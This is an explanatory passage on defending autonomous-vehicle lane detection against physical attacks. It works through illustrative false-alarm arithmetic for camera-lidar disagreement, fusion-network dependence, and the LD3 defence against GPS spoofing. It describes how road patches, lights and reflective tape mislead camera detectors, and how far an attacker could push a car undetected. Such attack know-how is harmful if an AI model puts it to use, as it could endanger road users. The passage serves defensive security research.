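This example uses illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that one stretch of road in a million has an attack that affects only the camera, and that the sensors disagree on 90% of attacked stretches and 5% of ordinary ones. Disagreement is then 18 times as likely on an attacked stretch (0.90 / 0.05), so observing it raises the chance of an attack from one in a million to about 1.8 in 100,000. If every disagreement triggered an alarm, a million stretches would produce about 50,000 false alarms and about one caused by an attack.

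Reducing ordinary disagreement would help far more than catching the remaining attacks. Detecting every attack would raise the ratio only to 20, while cutting ordinary disagreement to 0.5% would raise it to 180. An alarm would mean an even chance of attack only if ordinary disagreement fell to about one stretch in a million.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the disagreement. If other cars had reported a suspicious marking, so that the chance of an attack at that spot was already one in a thousand, the same disagreement would raise it to 1.8%.

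If each stretch were 100 m long, a 50 km drive would produce about 25 alarms, and a car can't brake hard at every one. *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that a naive consistency check could cause dangerous false alarms, and gives the example of a retroreflective road sign that is obvious to a camera but returns few lidar points.

### Why repeated frames add little

A lidar may scan the road ten times a second, so the software could wait for several disagreements in a row. If five disagreements were independent, their combined ratio would be 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, and the chance of an attack would rise to 65%.

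But successive frames show the same paint. If a line has worn away, the lidar will probably miss it in all five frames. Suppose 4% of ordinary stretches have a lasting cause of disagreement, such as wear or water, and 1% have a momentary one, such as scan lines falling between dashes. Waiting for five disagreements removes nearly all the momentary cases but none of the lasting ones. Even if the attacks that cause disagreement do so in every frame, the ratio rises only to 0.90 / 0.04 = 22.5, and the chance of an attack to about 2.3 in 100,000.

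Evidence with different sources of error would add more. Another car's lidar scan from a dry day could rule out water as the cause, though not wear. Neither water nor wear would affect an up-to-date map.

### A different line, no line or the same line

When the camera and lidar disagree, the lidar may show a line in a different place or no line at all. The next table divides the same illustrative percentages between these two cases.

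| Lidar result | Ordinary stretches | Camera-only attacks | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different line | 0.5% | 60% | 120 | 12 in 100,000 |
| No line | 4.5% | 30% | 6.7 | 0.67 in 100,000 |
| The same line | 95% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.01 in 100,000 |

The warning is strongest when the lidar shows a different line from the camera. A Dirty Road Patch that leaves the real paint uncovered should produce this result. An attack is still unlikely. In Sato and Chen's tests, camera detectors strayed in 5% to 30% of highway scenarios without any attack. But the car has a problem whatever the cause, because the two lines cannot both mark the same edge of its lane.

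If the camera and lidar disagree about where the lane line is, the car could slow gently, alert the driver and stay close to the last path on which both sensors agreed. Switching straight to the lidar's line would be risky because it might be an old marking left from roadworks. A driverless car could compare both lines with its map and stop if the conflict continued.

When lidar shows no line, that is much weaker evidence than when it shows one, because real lines often fade or disappear in lidar intensity. A missing line is more informative if the lidar still clearly shows similar lines nearby. It means almost nothing on a wet road where the lidar has shown no lines for the last kilometre. The car could keep following the camera's line, leave more distance to the vehicle ahead and ask the driver to pay attention. Hard braking would not be justified.

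The software should also distinguish bare road from missing data. Lao and colleagues propose flagging places where the camera detects a suspicious object but the lidar records few or no points. On a road, a puddle could leave the same gap in the lidar data as a mirror-like strip, so the gap would only be a reason for caution.

Agreement makes a camera-only attack about nine times less likely in this example. It is not evidence against a line forged with reflective tape if such a line produces agreement as often as a real one. It also doesn't show whether a real line still applies. The car can drive normally when the sensors agree, but it should keep checking the line against its map and surroundings.

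### When a network combines the sensors

Many systems feed camera and lidar data into one network, which outputs a single set of lane lines. This usually improves accuracy. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network called HIMap scored 65.5 out of 100 with cameras alone, 64.3 with lidar alone and 74.3 with both. The score covers lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. But the combined output does not normally show whether the two sensors disagreed, and the network may have learned to depend mostly on one of them.

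Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this dependence in *A novel multimodal fusion network based on a joint coding model*. They trained networks to find lane lines from camera images and lidar data containing reflectance, height and distance, then replaced one input with zeros. The table gives recall, the share of labelled line pixels that the networks found.

| Where the network combines the inputs | Both | Camera only | Lidar only |
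|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 85% | 57% | 20% |
| Midway | 86% | 52% | 49% |
| Midway, also trained to find the road | 89% | 56% | 68% |
| Early and midway, also trained to find the road | 90% | 76% | 50% |

A similar network trained on camera images alone also reached 85% recall, so adding lidar to the early-fusion network did not improve recall. Removing lidar from that network during testing, however, lowered recall by 28 percentage points. The drop was this large partly because the networks had never trained with a missing sensor. The data set was also small, with 383 pairs of images and scans, and recall does not account for false lines.

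Object detectors have shown the opposite dependence. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that the fusion networks of the time relied mainly on lidar and detected nothing when all lidar points were missing. The dominant sensor evidently depends on the task and the network, so developers have to test which one it is.

Randomly hiding one sensor during training can reduce this dependence. In *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), an object detector failed completely without lidar after ordinary training, but performed about as well as a leading camera-only detector after this training. Hao and colleagues applied the same idea to road maps. When the cameras failed, the original HIMap kept 63% of its normal score. Hiding sensors during training raised this to 87%, and adding their other changes raised it to 93%.

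The improvement did not extend to every fault. In simulated snow, which degraded both sensors, even the full method kept only 30% of its score. Dropping sensors during training also made HIMap more sensitive to misalignment between camera and lidar, reducing the share of its score it kept from 77% to 72%.

A false line in the camera image is harder to handle than a failed camera because the image still looks plausible. Training a network with missing sensors does not teach it to reject a false line. Adjusting each sensor's weight by how much data it supplies would not help much either. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a network that shifts weight between sensors as lidar points disappear, but a road patch that affects only the camera would leave the number of lidar points unchanged.

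*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* gives the best evidence of what happens under attack. The researchers simulated a bright light or a printed patch beside the road in 100 scenes with uneven road edges, such as forks and merges. They compared a camera-only version of the mapping network GeMap with a version that uses both cameras and lidar. One type of attack hid a turn, so the planner could not reach some of its goals. The other made a turn appear too early, so a planned path crossed the real road edge. Each cell gives the share of scenes with that problem before and after the attack.

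| Problem | Attack | Cameras only | Cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable goal | Light | 19% → 36% | 15% → 27% |
| Unreachable goal | Patch | 19% → 39% | 15% → 26% |
| Unsafe path | Light | 10% → 26% | 10% → 18% |
| Unsafe path | Patch | 10% → 21% | 10% → 16% |

The attacks did not alter the lidar data. Including those data reduced the added harm by 29% to 50%, but the misleading images still affected the map. The attacks targeted road edges, so they are only indirect evidence about paint. Accuracy on lane dividers fell less. When the patch hid a turn, it dropped by 4.2 points with cameras only and 1.6 points with both sensors.

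A separate cross-check would keep the conflict between camera and lidar visible, but it would require running two more detectors, each less accurate than the combined network. A car could steer by the combined network and use the separate detectors to check it. *SoK*, which reviewed 48 studies of attacks, lists the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap.

### How shared labels cause shared errors

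Separate detectors can make the same mistakes if they learned from the same labels. Zou and colleagues labeled lanes in the camera images and projected the lidar points onto those images, so one set of labels served both inputs. If annotators had mistaken a strip of crack sealant for a line, networks trained separately on the two inputs could both learn to report such strips as lines.

Even a small overlap in errors can make both detectors report the same nonexistent line much more often. Suppose each detector reports a nonexistent line in 2% of cases. If the errors are independent, both do so in 0.04% of cases. If half of each detector's errors come from the same faulty labels, both do so in about 1% of cases, or 25 times as often.

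Average accuracy, such as the near-equal scores of Gao and colleagues' camera and intensity detectors in bright light, does not show how often both detectors failed on the same image. A researcher would also need to count these shared failures to judge how well one detector can check the other.

### LD3, the nearest tested design

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest published design, which compares a camera's lane lines with the car's estimated position. It was developed for driverless cars that steer by localisation, estimating their position on a detailed map from GPS, lidar and motion sensors. False GPS signals can shift this estimate sideways, so that the car corrects an error that does not exist and drifts out of its lane in the opposite direction.

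Their defence, LD3, works as follows:

1. Look up the estimated position on the map and calculate its sideways distance from the lane centre, D_MSF.
2. Calculate the same distance from the camera's lane lines, D_LD. If the left line is nearer, this is half the lane width minus the distance to that line. The lane width comes from the map.
3. Update a running total: S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + |D_MSF − D_LD| − b).
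4. Raise an alarm when S_i exceeds a threshold τ.

In ordinary driving, the two distances never differed by as much as 0.6 m, so the team set b to 0.6 and τ to 0.1. Gaps smaller than 0.6 m leave the total at zero. A steady gap of 0.65 m triggers the alarm on the third reading, and a gap of 0.75 m triggers it on the first.

The team tested LD3 on four recorded drives in South Korea, two on local roads and two on highways. They simulated 562 attacks by starting the false GPS signals at successive moments. LD3 detected every attack before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms. The average sideways error at detection was below 0.5 m on each drive.

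These perfect scores come from only four drives, and the team chose the settings using the same data. Many of the 562 attacks also cover overlapping stretches of road, so they are not 562 independent observations. In a test on a 25 km night drive, LD3 detected all 98 simulated attacks and raised no alarms on the 98 matching ordinary segments. Even if those segments were independent, zero alarms in 98 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, far above the one in a million needed in the illustrative example.

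After an alarm, LD3 stops the car in its lane, because pulling over would require a reliable position. It keeps steering while it brakes, using a weighted combination of the two estimates. Shen and colleagues give the uncertainty assigned to the localisation as:

R_MSF = λ · √(ΣD_MSF / ΣD_LD) + (1 − λ) · P_MSF

The sums cover recent distances from the lane centre, P_MSF is the uncertainty that the localisation software reports, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The camera's formula swaps the roles of the two sources, so whichever source places the car farther from the centre gets a higher uncertainty and less influence on the steering. On the recorded drives, every simulated stop ended within the lane, whereas with braking alone, over 75% of the attacks on one highway drive still pushed the car as far as the attacker intended.

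The team also drove a full-size test vehicle in a car park. With LD3, the vehicle's maximum deviation averaged 0.27 m at 2 m/s and 0.36 m at 4 m/s. Without LD3, it strayed more than 2 m before someone stopped it. The lane lines came from the map and the vehicle's true position instead of a camera, so the test covered LD3's response but not real lane detection.

When a simulation of LD3 applied the Dirty Road Patch's average false readings after an alarm, the car strayed only 0.08 m on average while stopping. Before an alarm, the patch cannot steer the car because the car follows its localisation instead of the camera. An attacker might still use a patch to make the car stop unnecessarily.

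LD3's 0.6 m tolerance would be too large to catch some attacks on lane centering. In the patch study, a sideways shift of 0.285 m counted as a successful attack on local roads, which is less than half that tolerance. A camera-lidar check could compare the lines farther ahead, where a false bend creates a larger gap before the car has moved sideways.

Shen and colleagues also calculated that an attacker could push the car up to 0.7 m without triggering the alarm if the camera's reading was exact, and up to 1.29 m if the attacker could exploit a rare error in it. They did not test simultaneous attacks on localisation and lane detection, which they considered hard to coordinate because an attacker cannot predict where false GPS signals will take effect. Deceiving a camera and a lidar lane detector together may be much easier, because one strip of reflective tape could affect both.

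### Erasing and moving the paint in lidar data

LD3 works best if localisation does not depend on the same lane lines as the camera. In an appendix, Shen and colleagues tested for this independence in the lidar software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Apollo's software uses the positions and intensities of lidar points, while Autoware's uses only positions.

The team edited recordings from five drives in two ways. To erase the lane markings, they gave every ground point the median ground intensity. To move them, they transferred the markings' high intensities to points half a lane to the side and gave the original points the median intensity. They compared the results with those from the unedited data.

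| Measurement | Apollo | Autoware |
|---|---|---|
| Position error, original | 0.064 m | 0.076 m |
| Position error, markings erased | 0.065 m | 0.076 m |
| Position error, markings moved | 0.063 m | 0.076 m |
| Correlation of uncertainty with original, markings erased | 0.89 | 1.0 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with original, markings moved | 0.64 | 1.0 |

Apollo's average position error barely changed, even when the markings moved by half a lane. Shen and colleagues suggest that buildings, the layout of the roadside and traffic signs matter more than lane markings for finding a position on a map. The erasure test was stricter because it removed arrows, patches and every other difference in brightness on the road surface, as well as the lane markings.

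They conclude that lidar localisation is largely independent of lane markings. This is convincing for Autoware, whose software could not have responded to the edits. For Apollo, it holds for the average position but less well for the uncertainty. A correlation of 0.64 means the original uncertainty explains only about 41% of the variation in uncertainty after the markings moved. The uncertainty helps determine how much weight the lidar position gets against GPS, so paint can still influence the final position estimate. An average error could also hide brief shifts, and paint may matter more on an open road with few buildings or signs.

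A localiser that reads paint is therefore not fully independent evidence about a painted line. Worn paint could weaken both the lane detection and the position estimate, and a forged line could distort both, so their agreement does not amount to two separate confirmations. Even with Autoware, LD3 takes the lane width for the camera's calculation from the map at the estimated position, so a map error could affect both sides of the comparison.
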